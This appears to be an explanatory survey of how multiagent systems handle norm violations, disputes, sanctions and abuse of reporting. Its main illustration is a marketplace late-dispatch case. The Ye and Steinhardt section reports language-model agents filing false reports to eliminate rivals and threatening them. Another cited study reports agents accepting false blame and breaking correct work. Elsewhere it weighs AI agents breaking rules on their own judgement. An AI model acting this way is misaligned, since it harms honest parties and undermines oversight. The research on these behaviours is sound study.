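Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, ask what makes a reason for breaking a norm legitimate. An agent might want to promote the interests or values of the person it represents, promote the public interest, or protest against the norm. Whatever the reason, they apply three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If a driverless car drives on the wrong side of the road and claims that it was avoiding a collision, the tests are:

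- Objective: was a collision really about to happen?
- Subjective: did the car believe that it was?
- Practical: was it wise to risk several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one?

Singh and Singh look for evidence in court cases, where people have argued about violations at length and with a lot at stake. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a stranger's dock. The dock owner's employee untied it, the boat was destroyed and the family were hurt. The Supreme Court of Vermont held that necessity justified using the dock, so the family had not trespassed.

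Two cases about therapists show how much the circumstances matter. In *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the US Supreme Court protected a therapist who had refused to hand over notes of sessions with a client. In *Tarasoff*, a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court allowed her parents to sue over the therapist's failure to warn her or them. Loyalty to a client justified silence in the first case but not in the second, where somebody's life was in danger.

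The reason for a violation can also make it more or less defensible. Singh and Singh imagine a volunteer who overstates a poor client's income on a loan application. If he does it to help her buy an expensive house, he may leave her with payments she can't afford. If he does it to compensate for the bank's bias against minorities, they think the violation could pass all three tests. That is debatable, because the false figure still misleads the bank about whether she can repay the loan, and he could have challenged the bias openly.

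### The case against letting agents decide

An agent's freedom to break norms is a disadvantage to everyone who relies on them. B can plan around a 48-hour deadline only if S doesn't reconsider it for every order. Singh and Singh acknowledge that some legal philosophers think people must obey the law even when it conflicts with their own morality. Whether or not those philosophers are right, norms lose much of their value if every agent treats them as suggestions.

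The people who choose an agent's values may also have an interest in the outcome. Singh and Singh mention that Tesla announced an "assertive" driving mode in which a car might roll through a stop, although traffic laws generally require a complete halt. A manufacturer could describe this as respecting the passenger's preferences. Similarly, Singh and Singh's hypothetical banker might relax lending rules for members of his own ethnic group because of his personal values, denying everyone else equal treatment.

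Agents may also fail to foresee the harm that a violation will cause. Singh and Singh discuss *Palsgraf*, in which railway workers helped a man board a moving train. He dropped a package of fireworks, and the explosion knocked over a scale that injured a woman on the platform. The court found that the railway was not negligent because its workers could not have foreseen this. Singh and Singh conclude that an agent has no duty to break a norm if it can't foresee the harm from following it. Limited foresight is an equally good reason to be cautious about breaking a norm. S might release a battery early because its own test found no fault, without knowing that the marketplace had just received a recall notice. If a thousand sellers run on the same model, they may all make this mistake on the same day.

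*PAVE* (2026), a design for simulated societies of agents that run on language models, tries to stop agents from confusing what is useful with what is legitimate. The model scores the benefit of breaking a rule from 1 to 100, but a high score doesn't permit the violation. A separate judgement must find that the situation meets three criteria, including proportionality, which requires the violation to be the minimum action needed. A reviewer can check this judgement separately from the score, but the model may still judge its own case too favourably.

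Singh and Singh suggest asking a person to intervene in difficult cases, which seems right whenever there is time. S can message the marketplace about a leaking battery and wait for an answer, but a car about to crash has no time to ask. An agent that acts alone should report the violation immediately, so that somebody can contest its judgement.

### Four kinds of disobedience

Slavkovik and colleagues use "disobedience" for intentional violations. They distinguish four kinds, and think that an institution should respond to each one differently:

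| Kind | Example | Agent's attitude | Institution's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time. | Hides the violation and hopes to avoid a sanction | Sanctions it and checks whether monitoring is good enough |
| Justified exception | A robot guide dog ignores the command "forward" because a car is running a red light. | Doesn't mind who knows, and expects no sanction | Records the violation and waives the sanction |
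| Civil disobedience | Activists post images about breast cancer checks and breastfeeding that a platform bans as explicit. | Wants publicity and accepts the sanction | Sanctions it and records the protest for a review of the norm |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that he is rich enough to ignore fines. | Wants both publicity and the sanction | Sanctions it, ignores it as a call for reform, and may review the sanction |

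Civil disobedience is a separate category because it gives the institution information it needs. The platform's ban may have a sensible purpose but also cover images that could save lives. If moderators treat the activists like any other rule-breakers, the platform loses a chance to learn this. If a filter blocks every such image before anyone sees it, the activists can't protest in this way. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that as more of life moves online, designers will be tempted to replace norms with technical blocks, which could violate some of people's basic rights and take away their ability to disobey.

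In the rich owner's case, the speed limit may be reasonable, but the fine is too small to matter to him, so the institution should reconsider the fine.

### From monitoring to response

Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms separate from the enforcement policy. The norms determine which duties apply, how to resolve conflicts between them and what counts as a violation. The policy determines which sanction follows each kind of violation and when the institution accepts a justification, an excuse or an explanation. If the institution excuses the taxi with the sick passenger from its fine, the speed limit stays the same and the violation stays on record. Other drivers can't claim that the limit has changed, and an auditor can see how often the institution makes exceptions.

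The process has three steps:

1. **Monitoring.** The institution opens a case for every event it observes. The case contains the evidence, the agent's account and any argument that the agent offers. The institution works out which norms detached and whether the agent broke any. If information is missing or inconsistent, it completes the record and, where the context has changed, checks again. It then waives the sanction if the evidence supports a justification and the policy allows a waiver.
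2. **Classification.** If the agent has an acceptable excuse, the violation counts as unintentional. If the agent publicly declares the violation, gives an acceptable explanation, calls for reform and is ready to accept the sanction, it counts as civil disobedience. If the agent declares the violation but offers no argument, and there are signs that it is being provocative and wants the sanction, it counts as trolling. Everything else is a direct violation.
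3. **Response.** The institution applies the policy for that kind of violation. If it later changes the classification, it records the change.

This makes direct violation the default. A seller that was late by accident but can't prove its excuse is put in the same category as one that cheated on purpose, although the category is meant for intentional violations. The institution never has to prove intent. That may be acceptable for a $20 fee, but not if the classification could lead to suspension. An anonymous whistleblower could also be put in this category, because she doesn't declare what she did. Slavkovik and colleagues deliberately leave whistleblowing out of their design.

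Waivers can also cause disputes. In their analysis, the agent behind a justified exception expects that the norm did not detach and so was not violated, while the institution records a violation and waives the sanction. If the marketplace suspends sellers after ten recorded violations, S might want to contest one even though it paid no fee. The marketplace could avoid this by not counting waived violations towards a suspension.

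### Weighing obedience against open protest

The agent, for its part, has to decide whether to disobey at all. Slavkovik and colleagues adapt a method from the philosopher Chris Tucker, which gives each reason two weights. One measures how strongly the reason supports an option, and the other how strongly it counts against the alternative. For the banned health images, they compare open protest with obeying:

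| Reason | Supports | Weight for that option | Weight against the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Pressure for reform | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Openness | Protest | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding a ban | Obeying | 2 | 2 |
| Keeping norms stable | Obeying | 2 | 1 |

Let JW(A ∥ B) be the total weight in favour of choosing A over B, and RW(A ∥ B) the total weight against choosing B over A. The method then applies two tests:

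- A is acceptable against B if JW(A ∥ B) ≥ RW(B ∥ A). The weight for protest is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, and the weight against it is 2 + 1 = 3. Since 8 is at least 3, protest is acceptable.
- A is decisive against B if RW(A ∥ B) > JW(B ∥ A). The weight against obeying is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and the weight for it is 2 + 2 = 4. Since 5 is more than 4, protest is decisive.

The first result means the agent may protest, because the case for protesting is strong enough to answer the objections to it. It doesn't mean protest is almost three times as good as obeying. The second result means the agent may not simply obey, because the objections to obeying are stronger than the case for it. Open protest also beats posting the images secretly, by 6 to 4 on the first test and 4 to 3 on the second.

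The weights are illustrative, and a change of one point would alter the result of the second test. If the weight for avoiding a ban rose from 2 to 3, the comparison would be 5 against 5. The agent would then no longer have a duty to protest. Protesting and obeying would both be acceptable, and the agent would have to choose whichever was better overall. The agent assigns the weights itself, and the institution sees only its public conduct.

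Slavkovik and colleagues haven't implemented their design. They argue that a toy system for a narrow domain would have taught them no more about its weaknesses than conceptual analysis did. They also assume a single normative system, so the design doesn't cover a seller facing conflicting norms from a marketplace and a carrier. Most importantly for disputes, they implicitly assume that the institution is infallible. They acknowledge that agents have a right to contest decisions about detachment and sanctions, but leave such challenges to future work.

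This is a serious gap, because classifying a violation takes more judgement than reading a time in a log. S might accept that it was late but object to the lateness being recorded as a direct violation. The design already records every reclassification, so it could let S argue for one in the same kind of dialogue that the parties use to dispute a charge.

### Mitigating circumstances in contracts

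Businesses often forgive a breach to keep a good partner. *Handling Mitigating Circumstances for Electronic Contracts* (Miles, Groth and Luck, 2008) proposes a way for software to do the same. In its example, an engine manufacturer has to keep an airline's aircraft supplied with working engines. If an aircraft is on the ground for too long, the airline may deduct 30% from its monthly payment. But the airline may have contributed to the delay by sending data about the engine's condition late or by insisting on a parts supplier that delivered late.

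When the data arrive late, the procedure has four steps:

1. The monitor finds that an engine is overdue for servicing and reports a violation.
2. The airline's software looks for causes. One of its rules attributes the delay to late data if the manufacturer had the data for less than 10 hours.
3. The software compares the chain of causes with the airline's list of mitigating circumstances. Here the late data led to the unserviced engine, which led to the violation, and this chain is on the list.
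4. The airline reduces the penalty. Instead of deducting money, it sends a reprimand that acknowledges the circumstances.

The airline can also reconsider its own restrictions, such as its choice of parts supplier. The procedure depends on agents recording what they do, and why, as events happen, because nobody knows in advance which ones will lead to a dispute.

The 10-hour rule infers the cause of a delay from timing alone, so it can be wrong. If the manufacturer had no mechanics that day, it would have been late anyway, but it would still get the reduced penalty. If it had the data for 11 hours and the job took 12, it would get no reduction. Both companies should be able to dispute the inferred cause.

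Miles and colleagues let the airline choose whether to publish its list of mitigating circumstances. Publishing the list may let the manufacturer work out which violations would go unpunished, but without it the manufacturer can't tell whether the airline applied its own policy correctly. Publication seems better when the party enforcing the contract also benefits from the penalty, as the airline does here. The researchers call their work preliminary and had not tested it in practice.

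### Graded sanctions

A sanction can also depend on the circumstances from the start. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends a programming language so that designers write sanctions separately from norms and give each sanction its own condition. In the paper's example, an agent that fails to do its duty within three seconds has to pay a fine unless it is in an emergency. A second agent may then have to collect the fine within two seconds, and the system removes that agent if it doesn't.

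Because the norm and the sanction are separate, an agent can admit the violation and contest only the fine, by showing there was an emergency. The example also shows how sanctions can be out of proportion. The agent that broke the original norm loses some money, while the one that was slow to collect the fine loses its place in the system, with no exception for emergencies. A marketplace could use the same language to send a warning for the first late parcel, charge 10% for the second and suspend a seller only after many late parcels.

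Somebody has to carry out a sanction, and that person may also fail to do their duty. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) gives the example of a public square where a bystander who sees someone drop litter has a duty to call him out. If she stays silent, another bystander should call her out. The system also records when somebody has repaired or punished a violation. If S pays B the $20, the record can show both that S was late and that S has made up for it, and the marketplace can decide separately whether the violation still counts against S.

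Agents also sanction each other informally, and a good reason can prevent this. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022), an agent decides whether to let its owner's phone ring during a meeting. If the phone rings and the agent doesn't explain why, another person's agent would assume it had broken the norm against calls in meetings and would sanction it. If the first agent explains which norms it followed, the other may accept the explanation. If the other rejects it and imposes a sanction, the first agent adjusts how much it values each norm.

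*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) finds in a simulated pandemic that it is better for agents to share only the reasons that fit their own and others' values than to share every relevant reason. For example, an office worker without a mask might mention that the surroundings are safe. Selective sharing is good for getting along with a colleague, but not for a formal dispute, where the reasons an agent leaves out may be the ones that matter.

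### Remedies

Punishing S does not necessarily help B. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy, which they take from a discussion of failures in public services. Redress corrects the error or achieves the intended result in another way. Compensation pays for the harm, a sanction penalises whoever was responsible, and a guarantee of non-repetition changes rules, training or monitoring to prevent the same failure. In the marketplace, the remedies depend on who was right:

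| Remedy | S was late | S was wrongly charged because of a fast clock |
|---|---|---|
| Redress | S sends the parcel by express. | The marketplace refunds the fee and corrects S's record. |
| Compensation | S pays for a replacement that B had to buy. | The marketplace pays for S's time and lost sales. |
| Sanction | S pays a fine. | The carrier pays a fine if it knew about the clock. |
| Guarantee of non-repetition | S arranges a second carrier. | The carrier checks its scanners every day. |

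The late-dispatch norm combines two of these remedies, because the same $20 punishes S and compensates B. This works if S deserves the punishment. But if the marketplace excuses S, B loses the compensation despite having done nothing wrong. A better norm would separate the penalty from the compensation.

### When disputes should lead to a new norm

One dispute may be bad luck, but many similar disputes suggest a fault in the norm or its enforcement. If sellers contest 40 charges in three months and 30 turn out to involve faulty scans, the marketplace should repair the scanners. If those 30 instead involve the meaning of "outage", it should rewrite the norm. The number of violations alone doesn't show what to fix, so the marketplace needs to record why each charge succeeded or failed.

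Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, give a formal account of what it means to change a norm. Let Viol(M, N) be the set of all possible courses of events in system M that break at least one norm in the set N. Replacing N with N′ is a relaxation if

Viol(M, N′) ⊂ Viol(M, N),

so that everything the old norms allowed remains allowed and something else is allowed as well. A strengthening is the reverse. Any other change is an alteration, such as swapping which of two cars has to wait at a narrow stretch of road.

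A norm can also defeat its own purpose. In an example from Dell'Anna and colleagues, cars on a 10-kilometre road may not exceed 15 km/h, but the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes there. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so no driver who obeys the limit can meet that objective. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest applying the limit only in heavy traffic, applying it only to the first half of the road, or raising it to 20 km/h, which would cut the trip to 30 minutes.

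They also point out that cutting the fine from €10,000 to €5 would have a similar effect, because more drivers would then break the limit. This might work, but it would be unfair. Drivers would pay for doing what the designer wanted, and the most law-abiding ones would still be held back by the limit. A driver who contested the €5 fine would have a good argument that the norm was wrong.

Dell'Anna and colleagues count a norm as relaxed when it expires in more situations. This makes sense for a speed limit that ends halfway along the road, but a duty to do something by a certain time becomes stricter when it expires in more situations. For example, moving S's deadline from hour 48 to hour 40 would make the norm stricter.

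Dell'Anna and colleagues propose a system in which one component updates norms using records of violations and of whether the system is meeting its objectives. Yan and colleagues describe a similar role, a "legislator" that updates norms and sanctions based on the history of earlier sanctions. Dell'Anna and colleagues' study is preliminary, has no experiments and assumes that monitors are perfect. With imperfect monitors, false charges could make it look as if everyone were breaking a good norm. Records of successful challenges would help to correct this.

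A revised norm may need revising again. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) argue that norms and members' values never stay aligned permanently, because members come and go and their values change. But frequent changes make norms harder to follow and disputes harder to decide. The marketplace should at least publish each new version with a starting date, and not judge earlier conduct by a stricter version.

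### The end of the late-dispatch dispute

The original dispute between S and B can now end. S dispatched the parcel 52 hours after payment, and the platform had a 6-hour outage during that time. Suppose the marketplace finds that the dispatch interface was down for the first 3 hours of the outage. S's calls failed for the other 3 because its access key had expired, as B suspected, but S couldn't renew the key because the account page was still down.

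The marketplace's monitor counts only failures of the dispatch interface as outages, and the arbiter upholds that reading, so S took 49 hours and broke the norm by an hour. But S has two excuses, that it could not renew the key during the outage and that the marketplace had never published its definition of "outage". The first excuse is imperfect, since S could have renewed the key a day earlier. Together they are good enough for a one-hour delay, so the marketplace records an unintentional violation and waives the $20 fee.

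B's parcel was still late. The marketplace pays B $20 from its own funds because its outage and unclear norm contributed to the delay.

It then adds a definition to the norm: "An outage is any period when a marketplace function that the seller needs for dispatch is unavailable." This is a relaxation of the monitor's old reading. It is stricter than the reading that S first relied on, under which trouble anywhere on the platform counted. The three readings give different results for S's order, and for an otherwise identical order during an outage that affected only the search page:

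| Definition of "outage" | S's order | Order with only the search page down |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch interface down | 49 hours, late | 52 hours, late |
| Any function needed for dispatch down | 46 hours, on time | 52 hours, late |
| Any part of the platform down | 46 hours, on time | 46 hours, on time |

The marketplace also looks for other sellers that it charged while the account page was down and refunds their fees, even if they never complained. Under the new definition, a buyer could still argue that a seller didn't need the dispatch interface because it could have booked a carrier by phone. But that question is narrower than what "outage" means, and the marketplace can add the answer to the norm when somebody raises it.

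## Can reporting and challenging be abused?

If the marketplace suspends seller S, some of S's customers will go to rival sellers, so a rival has a reason to report S for late dispatch whether or not S was late. Reporting takes the rival a few seconds, while S has to find its records and answer. If the marketplace suspends sellers without checking the reports, one report is enough to remove a competitor. A rival might also get S to raise its prices by threatening to report it.

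Accused agents can abuse the procedure too. If a suspension starts only after the marketplace has decided every appeal, a seller that cheated can go on trading as long as it keeps appealing.

### Agents that report each other

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let language-model agents compete with each other, and report each other, in three simulated environments:

- **Social media marketing.** Each agent writes posts to promote a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising rules, ban deceptive claims among other things.
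- **Chatbot competition.** Two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms, adapted from OpenAI's policies, ban harmful content and require accuracy.
- **A shared fishery.** Each agent decides how many fish to take from a lake. The stock regrows, but it collapses if the agents take too many. The norms, adapted from a United Nations code, require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

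Half of the agents in each simulation were meant to comply with the norms and half were bad agents. The simulations ran for 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated each set-up with 8 random seeds. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing for the remaining rounds.

The researchers made bad agents in two ways. They fine-tuned some on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, fishing or reporting. They gave others one of three prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs, the next hinted that it could use the enforcement system to remove competitors, and the last told it outright to file reports to remove them.

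A language model judged afterwards which agents had broken a norm. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents, depending on the environment. Most disagreements arose because the cheaper judge missed violators. It missed between a fifth and a quarter of those the more expensive judge found. Some reports that the study counts as false may therefore have been accurate.

Under the simplest rule, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. With fine-tuned bad agents, this rule was nearly useless in the marketing and chatbot simulations, where it removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. The bad agents had not been trained to abuse reports, but some worked out how to do it. One wrote that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also sent private messages threatening rivals or asking other agents to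 report those rivals.

In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by the agents' incentives. A marketing agent benefits from losing any competitor, honest or not. But an agent that overfishes leaves less for everybody, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real offenders. This suggests that a marketplace should consider what an accuser gains from a false report. A carrier that has to handle badly packed batteries has good reason to report the sellers who actually send them, while a rival battery seller would gain from the removal of any competitor, even one that packs its batteries well.

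The fishery result did not hold for the prompted agents. Even those told only to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

The main findings also held with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the rate of false reports did not clearly rise with the number of competitors. In early trials of the chatbot simulation, agents rarely reported anyone, so the researchers prompted all agents to consider their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report. It is less certain how often agents would report each other without this prompting.

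### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compare five rules. They call the simplest one Naive. The others are:

- **Checked.** A small language model reads the norms, the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The platform removes the accused only if this checker finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire.** The same check applies, but if the checker rejects the report, the platform removes the reporter.
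- **RepVote.** Each agent has a score for how reliable its past reports were, and the platform runs a check only when the reports against an agent carry enough weight.
- **EscRepVote.** This works like RepVote, except that each false report counts more heavily against the reporter than the one before.

If checks have upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, its RepVote score is:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

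A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When it reports S, the platform adds the agent's score to a running total for S, and it checks S once the total reaches 2/3. So one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, while a report from an agent whose score has fallen below 2/3 needs other reports to make up the difference. After the check, the platform updates the reporters' scores and resets S's total to zero.

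A dishonest agent can exploit RepVote by mixing accurate reports with false ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call laundering. EscRepVote is meant to prevent this. It counts the first false report as three, the second as six, the third as nine, and so on:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Suppose a rival of S files two accurate reports for every false one:

| Reports checked so far | RepVote score | EscRepVote score |
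|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 accurate, 1 false | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 accurate, 2 false | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 20 accurate, 10 false | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Under RepVote the rival stays at 2/3 forever, so each of its false reports still triggers a check, but under EscRepVote its reports soon count for very little. By the researchers' formulas, an agent that files 300 reports could make 100 of them false without ever falling below 2/3 under RepVote, 42 if every false report simply counted three times, and 9 under EscRepVote.

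These calculations cover only a single agent with a fixed habit, not a group that coordinates its reports or an agent that changes its behaviour as its score falls. An agent that could leave and return under a new name would also start again at 2/3.

### How well the rules worked

To compare the rules, the researchers tracked the shares of violators and compliant agents that each rule had removed over the rounds. They combined these true and false removal rates into one score. Removing agents at random would give a score of 1, and a higher score means that the platform removed more violators for the same rate of wrongful removals.

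| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Hinted to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
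| Chatbot | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | Hinted to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery | Hinted to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

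EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, so it is the safest choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. Ye and Steinhardt report that, at the same rate of correct removals, their best rule had half Naive's rate of wrongful removals, though it still permanently removed some compliant agents.

Backfire did best in five of the six settings where the prompt hinted at or demanded abuse, because it soon removes agents that constantly file false reports. But it also removes honest agents when they make a mistake or when the checker wrongly rejects their accurate report. In the chatbot simulation with fine-tuned agents, it did worse than chance. In the marketing simulation with agents told to win, it removed about the same share of violators as EscRepVote but roughly twice the share of compliant agents.

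EscRepVote penalises honest mistakes less, because a false report reduces only the reporter's influence. However, mistakes never expire, and the penalty keeps growing. A careful buyer agent that is right about 95% of the time will make its sixth mistake after about 120 reports. By the formula, that mistake lowers its score below 2/3, so the platform no longer acts on its reports alone. The simulations were probably too short to reveal this problem. A marketplace could let mistakes expire after a year, but this would also help a patient false reporter.

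The checker was a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, because running a large one on every report would take too much computation. A better checker would probably improve every rule except Naive. Reliability scores also reduce computation, since reports from unreliable agents often don't trigger a check. EscRepVote used less computation on checks than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings.

### No chance to reply

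None of the five rules lets an accused agent reply before its removal, and there is no appeal afterwards. The checker reads the reporter's reason and the accused agent's recent actions. The platform handles all the reports at the end of a round, and the agents it removes take no further part. The remaining agents see a list of removed agents but don't learn who reported whom.

These rules therefore make it easy to accuse an agent but give the agent no way to contest the accusation. A reliability score may make the next false report less likely to succeed, but nobody reopens the case of an agent that the platform has already removed by mistake. For example, a marketing agent accused of a deceptive claim might have been able to show that the claim came straight from the product description it was given, but the checker would see only the post.

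A right of reply would have drawbacks too. Bad agents could use it to mislead the checker, and every reply takes time to read. Since Ye and Steinhardt didn't test one, their results don't show whether it would reduce wrongful removals. They suggest that future work could test milder penalties, such as temporary suspension or reduced visibility. A marketplace could combine a milder penalty with a right of reply by limiting S's new orders for a day while it waits for S's receipt, and suspending S only if the receipt doesn't rebut the charge.

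Some agents may also be bad at defending themselves. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes how language-model agents accept false accusations and damage correct work by trying to fix it. In its test design, an agent has done its job properly but can't access the evidence that would clear it. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. If S runs on a model that tends to accept false blame, a rival's false report could lead S to confess or to cancel a good order. The marketplace should therefore also notify S's principal, and look for evidence even when the accused agent admits fault.

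### Paying agents to monitor honestly

Another approach is to reward honest monitoring. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) proposes this for a website where agents post content. The site uses tokens because it can't rely on fines; an agent that owes a fine can leave and return under another name. An agent spends one token to post, and it can earn tokens by checking other agents' posts and finding a violation.

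If one post in five is bad, the reward for finding one is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average. Agents volunteer to check posts when they are running low on tokens. Newcomers start with none, so nobody can get free tokens by rejoining. The rewards come from other agents, chosen at random, which keeps the total number of tokens constant.

The results depend on whether agents break the norm by accident or on purpose. If violations are accidental and enough agents care enough about the future, the scheme has an equilibrium in which agents check every post and catch every violation, and no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by behaving differently.

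If violations are deliberate, perfect enforcement is impossible. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the same work, proves this. If monitors caught every violation, no agent would try one. Monitors earn tokens only for finding violations, so they would stop looking and claim that they had found nothing. Agents would then benefit from breaking the norm again. The site can still make violations arbitrarily rare.

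This scheme assumes that anyone who finds a violation can prove it almost instantly, so a false accusation fails at once for lack of proof and leaves nothing to dispute. That might work for a copied photograph, but not for a disagreement about whether an article is balanced or what counts as an outage.

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017) drop this assumption in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*. They consider communities such as Wikipedia, where applying a standard takes judgement. The site picks a committee at random from the volunteers and publishes a post only if more than half of the committee finds it acceptable. Since nobody can prove who is right, each member's reward depends on whether the others agree. A member who disagrees with the committee pays the poster one token. A member who joins a majority in finding a violation receives several tokens from the poster.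 A member who joins a majority in approving a post receives nothing.

The size of the reward is what makes honesty pay. Suppose one post in ten is bad and the rest of the committee almost never errs. The formula in the paper then sets the reward at about nine tokens:

| What the member does | Good post (90%) | Bad post (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and votes honestly | 0 | +9 | +0.9 |
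| Always approves without looking | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Always accuses without looking | −1 | +9 | 0 |

An agent that accuses everybody gains nothing and, under the exact formula, loses slightly if the committee sometimes errs. The main result is that, with enough patient agents, honest monitoring is close to an equilibrium and the chance of missing a violation stays below a limit that the designer chooses. That limit can't be arbitrarily low, because a lower limit requires a larger committee, and at some point the burden on members of checking a post outweighs the benefit of posting it.

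The calculation also assumes that members err independently. If each is wrong 10% of the time, a committee of ten lets through about one bad post in 7,000 and wrongly rejects about one good post in 600. The second rate is higher because a tie counts against the author. If false charges were the greater concern, a marketplace could decide ties in favour of the accused. But if all ten members run on the same language model, they may make the same mistakes, and the committee would then be hardly more reliable than one member.

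Collusion is a smaller problem if the group is small. With 500 volunteers, ten colluding agents have only about a 1.5% chance of getting two or more seats on a committee of ten. But the mechanism has equilibria besides the honest one, including one where every member always approves and one where every member always rejects. Alechina and colleagues expect the honest equilibrium to prevail because most members of such a community want its standards upheld. This is reasonable for Wikipedia but more doubtful for a market of competitors. Their model also counts only what agents gain from posting and lose by monitoring, so the token payments don't account for a seller's incentive to accuse S in order to win its customers.

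Random selection does reduce that temptation, and a marketplace could adopt it without the tokens. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents chose whom to report, so a bad agent could target its strongest rival. A committee member, by contrast, judges the post it is given and has only one vote. Ye and Steinhardt suggest occasionally requiring agents to review another agent chosen at random.

An institution can also test an accusation against what the accused does next. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a system for dealing with collusion among robots and other embodied agents. The system pays for reports but accepts one only if the accused agents' later actions fit the reported pattern. The paper argues that a false report then loses money on average. Under this system, an agent also earns more by reporting a plan early than by profiting from it first and reporting it afterwards. The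 method suits continuing misconduct such as price-fixing. It can't settle whether S sent one parcel late last Tuesday, because S's conduct this week isn't evidence of when that parcel was sent.

### Challenges filed to gain time

Now suppose seller T really has cheated its buyers and the marketplace wants to suspend it. T earns $50 a day, and an appeal takes five days. If the suspension has to wait for the appeal, T gains $250 from an appeal it is almost certain to lose. T's agent can write appeals with almost no effort, and if many sellers do the same, honest sellers will wait longer for decisions on their appeals.

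A fee is the obvious deterrent. Consider two sellers who each challenge a $20 charge, one with an 80% chance of winning and the other with a 5% chance. Leaving aside any benefit from delay, their average gains would be:

| Rule | Strong case (80%) | Weak case (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | +$16 | +$1 |
| $5 fee, never refunded | +$11 | −$4 |
| $5 fee, refunded to winners | +$15 | −$3.75 |
| $100 penalty for losing | −$4 | −$94 |

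The refundable fee works well here because it costs the seller with a strong case only $1 on average and makes the weak challenge not worth making. The $100 penalty deters both the strong challenge and the weak one. A person who can't spare $5 may still give up a good case, so the marketplace should waive the fee for anyone who would struggle to pay it.

None of these rules would stop T, because the delay alone is worth $250. A penalty would have to exceed $260 to make T's appeal unprofitable, and hardly any honest seller would risk that to dispute $20. It is better to take away the benefit of delay. The marketplace can hold a disputed $20 until it decides, so that neither side can use it. It could also withhold T's earnings during the appeal and release them if T wins.

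Starting every suspension immediately would remove the benefit completely but make false reports much more powerful. A rival could stop S from trading for five days with a single report, even if S later won its appeal. The choice should depend on how strong the evidence is and how easily the marketplace could undo the harm. Withholding money is easy to reverse, whereas a seller suspended in the week before Christmas may never recover its lost sales. If buyers are in danger, the marketplace may have to suspend a seller at once. It should then decide the appeal within hours and compensate the seller if the charge was wrong.

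Limits on the number of challenges need similar care. The marketplace can reasonably allow one appeal per charge and require new evidence before reopening a case. A cap of, say, five appeals a month would be unfair to a seller that received 40 false charges because one scanner's clock ran fast. The marketplace could instead group charges that seem to have the same cause and decide them together, which would also save it time.

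Agents should be penalised for dishonesty, not for losing a dispute. Forging a receipt deserves a penalty, as does reporting a parcel as late when the accuser knows it arrived on time. But S and B both had sensible readings of "outage", and one of them was bound to lose. Backfire's results show what can happen when an institution treats every unsuccessful accusation as abuse.

It would also be a mistake to apply reliability scores to an agent's defence. The marketplace can reasonably ask an accuser with a poor record for more evidence before it acts. But if lost appeals made an agent's later appeals count for less, the agents facing the most charges would gradually lose the ability to answer them. A group of rivals could flood S with reports until S had lost a few appeals, and S would then have trouble contesting even an obviously false charge.

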